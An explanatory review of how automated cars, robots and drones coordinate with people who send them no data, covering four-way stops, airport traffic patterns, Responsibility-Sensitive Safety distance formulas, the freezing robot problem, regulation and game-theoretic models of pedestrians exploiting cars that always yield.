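# Automated agents among unequipped and unpredictable people: evidence from road traffic and general aviation

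## How people coordinate on roads and at small airports without data links

Mixed traffic is traffic in which automated and human-operated vehicles or aircraft share space. Driverless taxis already drive among ordinary cars, cyclists and pedestrians in several cities, and small drones share low-altitude airspace with helicopters, gliders, crop dusters and light aeroplanes. Most of the people around these machines send them no data about where they are or what they intend to do. People coordinate by following written rules and unwritten habits and by watching each other, and a machine that joins them has to coordinate in the same ways. Researchers have studied how machines should do this through mathematical models, laboratory and simulator experiments, flight data, measurements on public roads and incident reports.

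### Two cars at a four-way stop

At a four-way stop, every road into the junction has a stop sign and none has priority. The *California Driver's Handbook*, published by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires everyone to stop and the first to arrive to go first. In a tie, the driver gives way to the vehicle on the right. When two cars arrive together on roads that cross at right angles, the state's vehicle code, as reproduced by Humboldt County, also requires the driver on the left to yield.

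The rule does not settle every case. When four cars arrive together, each has a car on its right, so the tie-break lets none of them start. When two cars face each other, neither has a car on its right, and *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the order is ambiguous if both want to turn left. In *4xStop; Whose Move?*, a New Zealand transport conference paper, Tuke (2019) found the legislation unclear about whose turn it is, and road users correspondingly unsure.

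Truong (2008), in *Observation and analysis of driver behavior at intersections in malfunction flash mode*, filmed one four-way stop in Georgia for two hours. Drivers there tended to alternate between roads rather than go strictly in order of arrival. After a car from the busier road had gone, the next car behind it would wait for a car on the side road, provided that car reached its line before the previous one had cleared the junction. If the car on the side road were automated and went strictly by arrival time, both cars would wait. Drivers also didn't always make the required full stop, mostly when nobody else was there. Of 187 who turned right from one approach in the quieter hour, 32 failed to stop completely with nobody else there, and only 4 did so with another vehicle present.

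The wording of the rule does not settle the conduct, either. A flashing red traffic light means the same as a stop sign, yet at junctions where faulty signals flashed red on all sides, Truong found that more drivers failed to stop and more went out of turn. (The comparison rests on a single four-way stop, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

An automated car at a stop line can use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect where each car is, how fast it is moving, when it reached its own line and whether its indicator is on. It cannot detect whether another driver has noticed it, or in what order that driver expects the cars to go.

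### Two aircraft in a landing pattern

At a non-towered airport, which has no working control tower, pilots arrange their own order by radio and by sight. Only about 4% of the nearly 20,000 active airports in the United States have a tower, according to Patrikar, Moon and colleagues (2021). For their paper, *Predicting Like A Pilot*, they recorded 111 days of traffic at a small non-towered airport in Pennsylvania.

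Pilots at such airports fly a traffic pattern, a rectangular circuit with the runway along one side. Aircraft usually take off and land into the wind. After take-off, the pilot flies straight ahead on the upwind leg. A left turn leads onto the crosswind leg, and another onto the downwind leg, which runs parallel to the runway, opposite to the landing direction. A third left turn puts the aircraft on the base leg, and a fourth on final, lined up with the runway.

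Suppose that one pilot joins the downwind leg while another comes straight in from several miles out, and both will reach the runway at about the same time. US regulations set few rules for how either pilot approaches the airport. They require left turns in the pattern, unless the airport has published a right-hand one, and they give the landing aircraft at the lower altitude the right of way. To prevent abuse of that priority, they forbid its pilot to use it to cut in front of someone already on final.

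Nearly everything else is advice. The Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Non-Towered Airport Flight Operations* (2023), which has no legal force, recommends joining the downwind leg at a 45-degree angle, opposite the middle of the runway and already at pattern altitude. It discourages straight-in approaches when others are in the pattern, because of the risk of a midair collision, but does not prohibit them. Pilots follow the circular loosely. The tracks that Patrikar and colleagues recorded form two clear lobes, one for each landing direction, with plenty of variation inside them. The researchers attribute the deviations to vague guidelines, differences in experience and aircraft type, the weather and the positions of other traffic. *Aviation Safety*, a magazine for pilots, describes pattern entry and radio technique as subjects of ongoing argument.

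The traffic pattern rests on an older principle called see and avoid. Whenever the weather allows, every pilot has to look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them, and a pilot who owes another the right of way may not pass over, under or ahead of that aircraft unless well clear. Pilots still have this duty when they fly the pattern correctly and make the right radio calls. Flight tests have shown that pilots are poor at spotting other aircraft by eye, but at an airport without a tower nobody else separates the traffic. A looser version of the principle applies to drivers. The California DMV tells them never to assume that others will yield, and to give up their own right of way where that would prevent a collision.

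A machine near this airport can receive position broadcasts from aircraft that send them, listen to the radio, and search the sky with cameras or radar. The receiver that Patrikar and colleagues installed also picked up radar tracks that a government service rebroadcasts for aircraft without a transmitter. An aircraft that neither transmits its position nor shows up on that radar does not appear in such a record.

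### Data links, signals and movement

A participant can learn what another intends from a data link, an explicit signal such as speech, a gesture or a light, or the other's movement.

The main data link in aviation is ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's GPS position, altitude and speed about once a second, while radar updates every 5 to 12 seconds. Electronic conspicuity means being detectable by others through such a broadcast, whether from ADS-B Out or a simpler device. A person, vehicle or aircraft is equipped if it has a working data link to tell others its position or intention, and unequipped otherwise. Pilots and regulators call an aircraft that is not broadcasting its position non-cooperative, which does not imply bad intent.

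Pedestrians, cyclists and nearly all cars transmit no data. In the air, GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes a mix of equipped and unequipped aircraft. The FAA requires ADS-B Out around the busiest airports and, over most of the country, above 10,000 feet. In parts of that airspace it exempts gliders, balloons and other aircraft originally certified without an engine-driven electrical system. Crop dusters and some helicopters that stay low and outside the required zones need no transmitter. Some military and law-enforcement flights may switch theirs off, and some private owners do not want one because others could track them.

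The FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting on ADS-B because it fears that their numbers would saturate the frequencies. A small drone can therefore receive a light aircraft's position over ADS-B but generally can't send its own that way. Small-drone rules require drones to give way to every other aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed removing that priority from aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but the proposal is contested.

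Even a perfect data link of this sort gives an aircraft's position and speed but not the pilot's next turn, so pilots also talk by radio. At a non-towered airport, they announce their positions and intentions on a shared channel called the common traffic advisory frequency (CTAF). In a self-announced call, the pilot gives the airport's name, the aircraft's call sign and preferably its type, where it is and what it will do next, then repeats the airport's name because several airports may share the channel. The FAA recommends a first call about ten miles out and further calls on entering the pattern and on the downwind, base and final legs. It asks pilots not to announce a place in the queue, such as "number 3 for landing", because controllers assign that order at towered airports. At non-towered airports, pilots use the calls to work out the order themselves.

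Radio position reports work only if pilots know the same terms. A pilot on an instrument approach may report the name of a waypoint that a pilot without instrument training has never heard of, so the FAA advises giving distance and direction from the airport instead. Pilots also need radios, which the procedures at non-towered airports generally do not require. A machine must also turn the speech into a position and match it to an aircraft.

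Drivers and pedestrians make little use of explicit signals. The California DMV tells drivers that a pedestrian who makes eye contact is ready to cross, and that a blind person who pulls in a cane and steps back usually means that the driver may go. But Merat, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Study Pedestrian Interaction with Automated Vehicles?*, recorded 989 pedestrian interactions at junctions without traffic signals in Leeds, Athens and Munich and found that fewer than 4% of pedestrians and 3% of drivers used a hand or head gesture. Horns and flashing lights were used in about 1% of interactions. Only 72% of pedestrians looked towards the vehicle as they crossed, so an automated vehicle that waited for eye contact would often not get it.

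Road users coordinate mostly through movement. Merat and colleagues concluded that pedestrians probably judged from the vehicle's behaviour whether it was yielding, and the answers of those they questioned afterwards agreed. Drivers, too, can take slowing down as an offer to let them go first. De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues, in *Road Safety Differences Between Priority-Controlled Intersections and Right-Hand Priority Intersections*, observed two similar Belgian junctions for 30 hours each, one with yield signs and one where every driver must yield to traffic from the right. At the unsigned junction, their statistical model estimated that the odds of the other driver going first were about 8.6 times as high when the driver with priority came to a full stop as when that driver only slowed. Some of those drivers may have stopped because the other car was plainly not going to, so the figure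 does not prove that stopping invites people to push in, but it does show that legal priority can have little effect once the driver who holds it has stopped.

In the air, pilots can infer what an aircraft will do next from its movement in the traffic pattern. An aircraft on the downwind leg at pattern altitude will very likely turn left and descend soon. A pilot without a radio can therefore still fit in by watching the wind indicator and the traffic and joining the same circuit.

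### Unequipped, norm-following and erratic people

A participant without equipment may still behave correctly. A pilot who flies a textbook pattern in an old aeroplane with no radio or transmitter is hard to find but easy to predict once found. The remedy is better sensing, which uncrewed aircraft get from detect and avoid, the sensors and logic they use to find other aircraft and keep clear of them.

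A machine can see someone who follows a local habit against the rules and still predict their behavior wrongly. An informal norm is a shared habit that settles who goes first and is either absent from the written rules or departs from them. At the Belgian junction without signs, which had such a norm, drivers broke the priority rule in 54 of 201 interactions (27%), compared with 15 of 182 (8%) at the signed junction. They broke it more often when the car from the quieter road had legal priority. One road carried about nine times the traffic of the other. Drivers on it often held their speed and looked to neither side, while drivers on the quiet road slowed or stopped and almost always looked. Both groups acted as if the busy road were the main road. De Ceunynck and colleagues note that the danger arises when a driver who applies the informal rule meets one who applies the formal rule. An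 automated car that knows only the written rule is the second driver at every such junction. Its designers cannot solve this by programming in a single norm because, as Yang and colleagues stress, norms on merging, following distance and right of way vary between places.

Erratic participants follow neither the rules nor local habits. Examples are a pedestrian who steps out without looking and a pilot who flies the circuit in the wrong direction with the radio on the wrong frequency. Learning local customs does little to help a machine deal with such people, so it has to rely on having room to react.

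It can be hard to tell a driver who is following a norm from one who is pushing in. In a University of California study, researchers at a four-way stop counted 12.4% of drivers cutting in front of someone who had arrived earlier, according to Slate's *Why Being Rich Might Make You a Jerk* (2014), an article that the university sponsored. Some of those drivers were no doubt rude, but the researchers went by order of arrival, and by that measure some of Truong's orderly drivers, who took turns by road, would also count as cutting in.

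### Caution, readability and exploitation

Anyone who designs a machine to operate among people like these has to decide how cautious to make it. A conservative machine keeps larger margins, or gives way more often, than a competent human would in the same situation. By this definition, a machine can be conservative just by obeying the law. A car on the busy Belgian road that slowed and yielded to the right every time would be obeying the law, but it would give way more often than the drivers around it, who might not expect it to brake. Driverless taxis have had similar trouble at four-way stops.

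The designer also has to make the machine readable, which involves two properties that are easy to confuse. Legibility is how quickly an observer can tell from an agent's movement what it intends to do. Predictability is how closely the movement matches what an observer who knows the agent's goal would expect. For example, a car that is going to yield can brake rather hard, well before it needs to, so that a pedestrian grasps its intention at once. This braking is legible but may be less predictable, because someone who already knew the car would yield might have expected a later, smoother stop.

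Another question is whether people will exploit the machine, meaning that they take priority from it because they expect it to yield, when they would not do so with a human. A driver who cuts in front of everybody is therefore not exploiting the machine. The aims behind the three questions also conflict, since a car that always yields, and shows early that it will, is the easiest to read but possibly also the easiest to exploit.

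Different kinds of study can give different answers to these questions for reasons that have little to do with the machines. Modellers can follow thousands of encounters but have to assume what people want, and a model in which people care only about saving time will almost inevitably predict exploitation. Experimenters can control the machine's behaviour. Yang and colleagues had 50 New York drivers meet, in virtual reality, a car that always tried to yield, one that never did and one that responded as human drivers had in earlier recordings. The drivers were less stressed and less hesitant with the responsive car, but people in virtual reality can't be hurt or made late for work. Flight recordings capture pilots facing real risks but are sparse where unequipped aircraft fly. Roadside observers see everyone who passes, usually at only one or two junctions, but can only guess at their motives.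 Incident reports cover encounters that went wrong and that someone had a reason to report, with no count of the uneventful ones.

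## Models of caution: safe distances and why careful agents get stuck

A driver in the middle lane of a busy motorway has cars on all sides and cannot rule out a crash, because any of them could swerve or fail to brake. The only way to guarantee that nobody ever hits an automated machine is to keep it off the road. A model of caution therefore has to assume something about what other people will do. Pessimistic assumptions can leave the machine unable to move, and optimistic ones can let it drive into people who don't behave as expected.

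### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a worst-case model for cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They wanted a proof of safety because they thought test driving could never supply enough evidence. Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per million hours, and the three expected society to accept machines only at about a thousandth of that rate. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. Even then, a car that averages one fatal crash per billion hours has at least a 13% chance of getting through a billion hours without one. Simulation may also fall short, because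 a simulator that correctly predicts the crash rate of one driving policy may leave out some way that the next policy confuses human drivers.

RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the tort law principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Under its five rules, a driver should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give, should take care where the view is limited, and should avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

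The first rule leads to a formula for following distance. The worst case starts with the front car braking hard. The driver behind takes a moment to respond, happens to be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes only gently. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the rear car still stops in time:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

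- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- $b_{\min}$ is the gentlest braking allowed to the rear car once it has responded.
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.
- The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero.

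One car follows another, both at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 7.5 m during the half-second at its original speed and another 0.4 m by accelerating. It is then travelling at 16.5 m/s and needs 34.0 m to stop. The front car stops in 14.1 m. The safe distance is 7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 27.8 m, which is nearly two seconds of travel at 15 m/s.

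Much of that distance comes from assuming that the front car may brake twice as hard as the rear one. If both brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to 10.8 m. If instead the rear driver needs a full second to respond and the other values stay the same, it rises to 42.9 m. If $b_{\max}$ is infinite, meaning the front car could stop dead, it is 41.9 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this last setting because traffic could not flow normally under it. They argue that regulators should choose the values, since these define what one driver may assume about another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the RSS rules in a logic of obligations and permissions, describes the values as a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and calls that line social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

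### When a human merges into the gap

Another driver may see a 27.8 m gap as enough room to move into. If a car 4.5 m long, also doing 15 m/s, moves into the middle of the gap, it leaves about 11.7 m between itself and the automated car behind, well under the safe distance.

Under RSS, the merging driver is at fault. The model counts a situation as dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and what each driver should have done depends on which distance became too short last. Here the cars were already too close lengthwise while in separate lanes, so the sideways movement created the danger and the merging driver should have stopped it.

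The automated car still has to get out of danger if it can do so without causing another crash. If it starts to brake at 4 m/s² after half a second, it regains a safe distance after another 0.9 s, when its speed has dropped from 54 to 41 km/h. To return to 54 km/h it has to let the gap grow back to 27.8 m, which is again large enough for another car to move into. The cars behind it slow down each time. The draft EU rules reprinted in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) are less strict. They allow a car to lose its following distance temporarily when someone cuts in, and require it to readjust.

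The automated car has a harder time when it is the one merging. With the same values, it needs 27.8 m behind the car ahead and, if the driver behind takes a second to respond, 42.9 m in front of that driver. With its own length, that makes a gap of about 75 m, or five seconds of empty lane, and in dense traffic it could wait a long time for one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They reject as over-cautious a rule that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, and they would let a car without priority join a road as long as the car with priority can stop in time. But a designer still has to choose a response time and a braking rate to define "in time".

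### What the proof covers

The proof for RSS considers any two cars. They cannot collide while they are a safe distance apart, so the distance must become unsafe before a collision can happen. When it does, the rear car responds within $\rho$ and then brakes until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The safe distance is defined so that the rear car cannot hit the front car in the meantime. The same argument then applies from the new safe position. A car surrounded by others calculates the acceleration limit that each neighbour imposes and obeys the strictest. The limits cannot contradict each other because the rules never require a car to speed up to avoid one behind it, which might conflict with braking for one in front.

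*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked version of RSS, written in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. It proves that the model has no collisions along the lane and is optimal in that direction. The proof does not cover sideways movement.

The result is mathematically certain if the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$, the automated car responds and brakes as the rules require, and its sensors have measured the positions and speeds correctly. (The 2017 paper treats sensing errors separately.) If the front car in the example brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 12.5 m, about 1.6 m less than the formula assumes. A rear car that does no more than the rules require then hits it at about 13 km/h. A real automated car would probably brake harder than the minimum and stop in time, but the proof doesn't establish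 that.

The guarantee also gets weaker when other people break the rules. RSS rules out collisions if everybody complies, and *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to driver assistance in human-driven cars, attaches the same condition to its guarantees. When somebody does not comply, the proof shows only that the automated car will not cause a crash, so its passengers could still be in one. The duty to take evasive action helps, but the automated car plans its evasion on the assumption that the other driver will keep braking, accelerating or drifting sideways as they are now. A driver who swerves one way and then back breaks that assumption too. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts the same limit on what a single vehicle can ensure, and describes the guarantee as extending one or two seconds ahead.

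Fault under the model can also differ from fault as local drivers see it. At the Belgian junction, drivers on the busy road kept their speed even though the written rule gave priority to cars from the quiet road. An automated car that took that priority would not be at fault, but it might well be hit. RSS avoids this by forbidding a driver to take a right of way that others are not giving. The car then has to wait, possibly for every car on the busy road.

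### The freezing robot problem

A cautious agent freezes when it stops or stalls because every available action looks unsafe to it. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. They studied robots that move through crowds of pedestrians, where there are no lanes and nobody has formal priority. The problem arises in four steps:

1. The robot predicts where each person will go, one at a time, as if the robot weren't there.
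2. The further ahead it looks, the larger the area in which each person might be.
3. It rejects every path that crosses one of these areas.
4. In a crowd the areas run together until they cover every path, and the robot stops or wanders off on a pointless detour.

Suppose two people walk side by side down a corridor towards a robot, with 4 m of clear space between them. The robot is 0.6 m wide and plans to pass between them. Its uncertainty about each person's position grows by 0.5 m for every second it looks ahead, so the space it can count on shrinks by 1 m per second. At 3.4 s ahead, only 0.6 m is left, the robot's width. If the robot will not reach them for another 5 s, it finds no clear path, although they will probably pass with metres to spare.

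With only two walkers, the robot just has to wait. After 1.6 s, the walkers are 3.4 s away and the path reopens. In a dense crowd, there are always more people further back, and the robot has to find a path through all of them at once.

Better prediction alone is not enough to prevent freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from Trautman and Krause's line of work that a robot that knew everybody's exact path could still freeze if it had no model of how people and robots cooperate. If two walkers are 0.5 m apart, a robot 0.6 m wide cannot fit between them, even if it forecasts their paths perfectly. A person of the same width would keep walking, and each walker would shift a little to the side. The gap opens only because the walkers respond, so a robot that does not model their response will never find it. A car trying to merge into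 dense traffic faces the same problem.

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict that people will also make room. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) describes how this works. The robot considers its own future path and everybody else's together and assigns a probability to each combination, instead of treating people as moving obstacles to plan around. Combinations in which someone walks into the robot or makes a huge detour are unlikely. In the most probable combination, everyone usually makes a little room. The robot follows its part of that combination until the next observation arrives, then recalculates the probabilities. The 2017 paper estimates these probabilities from recorded pedestrian paths, so that the robot will move more as people do.

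The robot may head for a gap that does not exist yet. If one of the two walkers is looking at a phone, the gap stays at 0.5 m, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on how late the robot abandons its plan. If both move at 1 m/s and the robot can brake at 1 m/s², it needs one second to stop. In that time it travels 0.5 m and the walker travels 1 m, so it has to abandon the plan while they are still at least 1.5 m apart. Replanning at every step gives the robot a chance to notice the problem, provided that it checks whether the walker has begun to move over. A car that edges into a lane because it expects the next driver to slow has to make the same calculation at much higher speed. The recorded data may also be a poor guide, because they show pedestrians making room for each other, and pedestrians may treat a machine differently.

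Other designers try to keep the robot out of such situations. *Frozone* (2020) presents a method that calculates the zone around pedestrians in which a robot might freeze and steers the robot away from it early. In the paper's tests, the robot froze less often than with existing collision-avoidance methods and was less obtrusive to pedestrians. *Frozone* acknowledges that the method cannot eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

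### Reasonable assumptions in standards and regulation

Standards bodies and regulators have sought a middle course, requiring a machine to allow for bad behaviour by others only as far as it is reasonably foreseeable. IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, sets out which kinds of assumption about other road users a safety model should contain, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but leaves others to choose the numbers.

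UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, does contain some numbers for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. These systems must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. According to the text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in if that vehicle is slower and holds its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, and enough time remains before a collision. The time needed is the difference in speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 s. For a car at 15 m/s and a merging vehicle at 10 m/s, this comes to 0.77 s, or a gap of 3.8 m. Under RSS, with the values used earlier, any gap below 35.7 m would be dangerous in that case. The regulation's figure identifies crashes the car must be able to avoid, while the RSS figure is the distance at which it should start responding.

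In situations that its text does not specify, Regulation 157 requires the car to limit risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. Applying this rule means deciding what such a driver can do. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, published by the European Commission, describes two models that the regulation offers for classifying three kinds of motorway event as preventable or unpreventable. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) tried to define "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable" in terms of probability. The slides for the accompanying talk, *What collisions are reasonably foreseeable and preventable?* (2022), end with unsolved problems. The method needs a great deal of data, nobody has settled how rare an event must be before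 it stops being foreseeable, and it is unclear how to model a skilled and attentive driver.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved newer rules that apply to automated driving in general (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. The first, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, dates from 24 June, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). It does not bind drivers or manufacturers directly. Each country that signed the treaty is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into national law. A country may decline by giving its reasons in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, is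 for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

Neither version does what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked of regulators. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley (2026), quotes the draft of the global regulation as requiring that an automated system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no numerical performance limits. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, and monitor their vehicles once these are on the road. So the manufacturer still decides how hard to assume the car in front might brake, though an authority can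 challenge the choice. In its comments on the draft, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objected that comparison with a hypothetical competent and careful driver is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring equivalence.

The new rules also count excessive caution as a fault, because an automated car must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance that the UK proposed on this point in April 2026. Joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic would all be acceptable, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed. Designers would therefore not have to make a car wait until it can merge without affecting anybody, a requirement that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had rejected as unworkable. It is harder to say how long a car may hesitate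 before the disruption becomes unreasonable. The working group's agenda for 7–11 December 2026 in The Hague, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the assessment of competent and careful driving and interactions with other road users.

### Planners that adjust their caution

RSS uses the same margins whether the driver ahead looks steady or lost. Some recent planners adjust their caution to how certain their predictions of people's behaviour are. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one built with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The reward favours fast travel, with a heavy penalty for collisions and smaller ones for jerky driving.

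The planner first estimates, for each nearby human driver, the probability of five actions: keeping speed, accelerating, slowing, moving left and moving right. It measures the uncertainty of each estimate by its entropy, $H = -\sum p \log p$, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all five are equally likely. It then averages the entropies, giving closer drivers more weight, to get $\varepsilon$, which sets how much error in its predictions the planner allows for. An ordinary planner would value an action by its average outcome under the predicted probabilities. This one uses the worst average it can get by shifting up to $\varepsilon$ of the probability from some outcomes to others.

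Suppose one human driver is nearby, with a 90% chance of staying in lane and a 10% chance of cutting in. With natural logarithms the entropy is about 0.33, so the planner values its actions as if the chance of cutting in could be as high as 43%. At 99% and 1% it would allow for about 7%. At 50% each the entropy is 0.69, which is enough to treat the cut-in as certain. The planner therefore shifts smoothly from relying on its forecast to assuming the worst as the forecast becomes less certain, and with a driver it can't predict, it behaves much like the frozen robot. It is less cautious than this suggests because the training program only approximates the worst case, by sampling, and because the planner weighs a possible crash against the reward for making progress instead of ruling out every risky path.

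Cheng and colleagues tested the planner in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on roads with two, three and four lanes and a mixture of simulated aggressive, normal and cautious human drivers. They report better safety and comfort than five earlier methods, with no loss of traffic efficiency. But Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that SUMO and similar simulators usually control human drivers with simple rules, which don't easily reproduce how much real individuals vary and adapt. A planner may therefore learn to be unsure about the wrong things. A simulated driver with an assigned style also won't learn to take advantage of automated cars that hang back, as a real driver might.

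## Models of bargaining: what happens when people know the machine will yield

People who have watched an automated car brake for everybody may start to count on it. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out where this could lead.

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and an oncoming car are in a similar position at a crossing without traffic lights. Suppose that going first is worth 10 to either side, waiting is worth 0, and a collision is worth −10,000 to each. Each cell of the table gives the pedestrian's payoff first, then the car's.

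| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 10, 0 | −10,000, −10,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |

The pedestrian does better to cross if the car yields and to wait if it keeps going, and the car's best choice depends on the pedestrian in the same way. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, the pedestrian crosses and the car yields; in the other, the car goes and the pedestrian waits. The payoffs do not determine which equilibrium people settle on, but local custom can. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* points out that where pedestrians usually wait, stepping out is riskier, which gives them a further reason to wait.

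A pedestrian rarely knows for certain what the car will do. If $p$ is the chance that it fails to yield, the expected value of stepping out is $10(1-p) - 10{,}000\,p$, which is positive only when $p$ is below 10/10,010, or just under 0.1%. If one driver in 200 fails to yield because they are drunk or looking at a phone, the expected value is about −40, so the pedestrian waits, although the other 199 drivers would have stopped. With a machine that always yields, $p$ is zero, and the pedestrian gains 10 every time by stepping out, whoever has the right of way.

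### Millard-Ball's crosswalk argument

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this reasoning to whole cities. Pedestrians today usually give way to cars even where the law favours them, because they have far more to lose and cannot rule out an inattentive or drunk driver. An automated car is never drunk or distracted and follows the law, so pedestrians could cross in front of it with impunity. They would also gain by acting unpredictably, because stepping into the road forces a cautious car to slow down. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason. Millard-Ball's journal article, which *Playing Chicken* summarises, compared the passenger's experience to a drive among "unaccompanied five-year-old children" (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

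Millard-Ball saw several possible outcomes. Cities could accept the change, leave their centres to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers at the edge. They could put up fences, remove crossings and fine jaywalkers, so that pedestrians would be deterred by the fear of a ticket instead of a collision. Or people might keep driving themselves, because pedestrians are still wary of human drivers, who can therefore get through town faster.

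The argument holds only if the car has room to stop. A car at 15 m/s that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² travels about 22 m before it stops, so a pedestrian who steps out 15 m ahead of it is in danger even if the car is programmed to yield.

Pedestrians must also either be able to tell which cars are automated or meet few human drivers. Millard-Ball concedes this, according to TransportXtra's *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study*. Suppose that one human driver in 100 would fail to stop and that all cars look alike. With the payoffs above, stepping out is worthwhile only once about 90% of cars are automated. If pedestrians can recognise automated cars, stepping out is worthwhile from the first one they meet. Today's robotaxis are easy to recognise by their roof-mounted sensors.

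### Sequential chicken and the threat that has to remain

A real encounter lasts several seconds, and each side can see what the other is doing and adjust. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled this as a series of games of chicken, now known as sequential chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross. The model divides the paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both choose at the same moment to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares). They cannot steer, stop or signal. Each loses time by going slow, and both receive a large penalty if they reach the crossing point together.

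The solution works backwards from the end. Let $y$ and $x$ be the number of squares that the car and the pedestrian still have to cover. The value of being at $(y, x)$ is the value of a two-by-two game like the one in the table, whose four cells are the positions that the players could reach next:

$$v_{y,x} = \text{value of}\begin{bmatrix} v_{y-1,\,x-1} & v_{y-1,\,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,\,x-1} & v_{y-2,\,x-2} \end{bmatrix}$$

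At the end, each player has either crossed or collided, so those values are known and a computer can fill in the rest square by square.

When the two players are level, the best strategy for each is to slow at random, with a probability that is small at a distance and rises towards one half as they get close. It rises to one half because the players are not allowed to stop. At the last opportunity, they collide if both slow down or both go fast, and neither can tell which of them should slow. Once one slows and the other does not, the tie is broken and the faster one passes first.

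Neither player ever becomes certain to yield. If the car were sure to slow five squares out, the pedestrian would hold speed until then, and the car would gain nothing by waiting that long to yield. To get its share of the road, a machine must therefore leave some chance, however small, that it will not yield and a collision will follow. A car that removes this chance ends up frozen, this time because pedestrians have learned to walk in front of it. Fox and colleagues derived this result for players who show their intentions only through their position, and suggested that other signals might reduce the risk.

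In theory, a small risk of being hit could deter pedestrians so well that cars would almost never hit anyone. With the payoffs in the table, a car that kept going 0.2% of the time when somebody stepped out would deter every pedestrian who calculated the risk. But some people would step out anyway because they were distracted, drunk or too young to understand the danger. If they made up 1% of a million encounters, the fleet would hit 20 of them. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call deliberately provoking a crash "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution", and warn that the law might treat such a death as premeditated by the programmers.

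In the model, the side with less to lose from a crash goes first more often. Camara and Fox observe that a heavy SUV can therefore be a rational purchase for someone in a hurry, but that the advantage disappears once everyone else has one.

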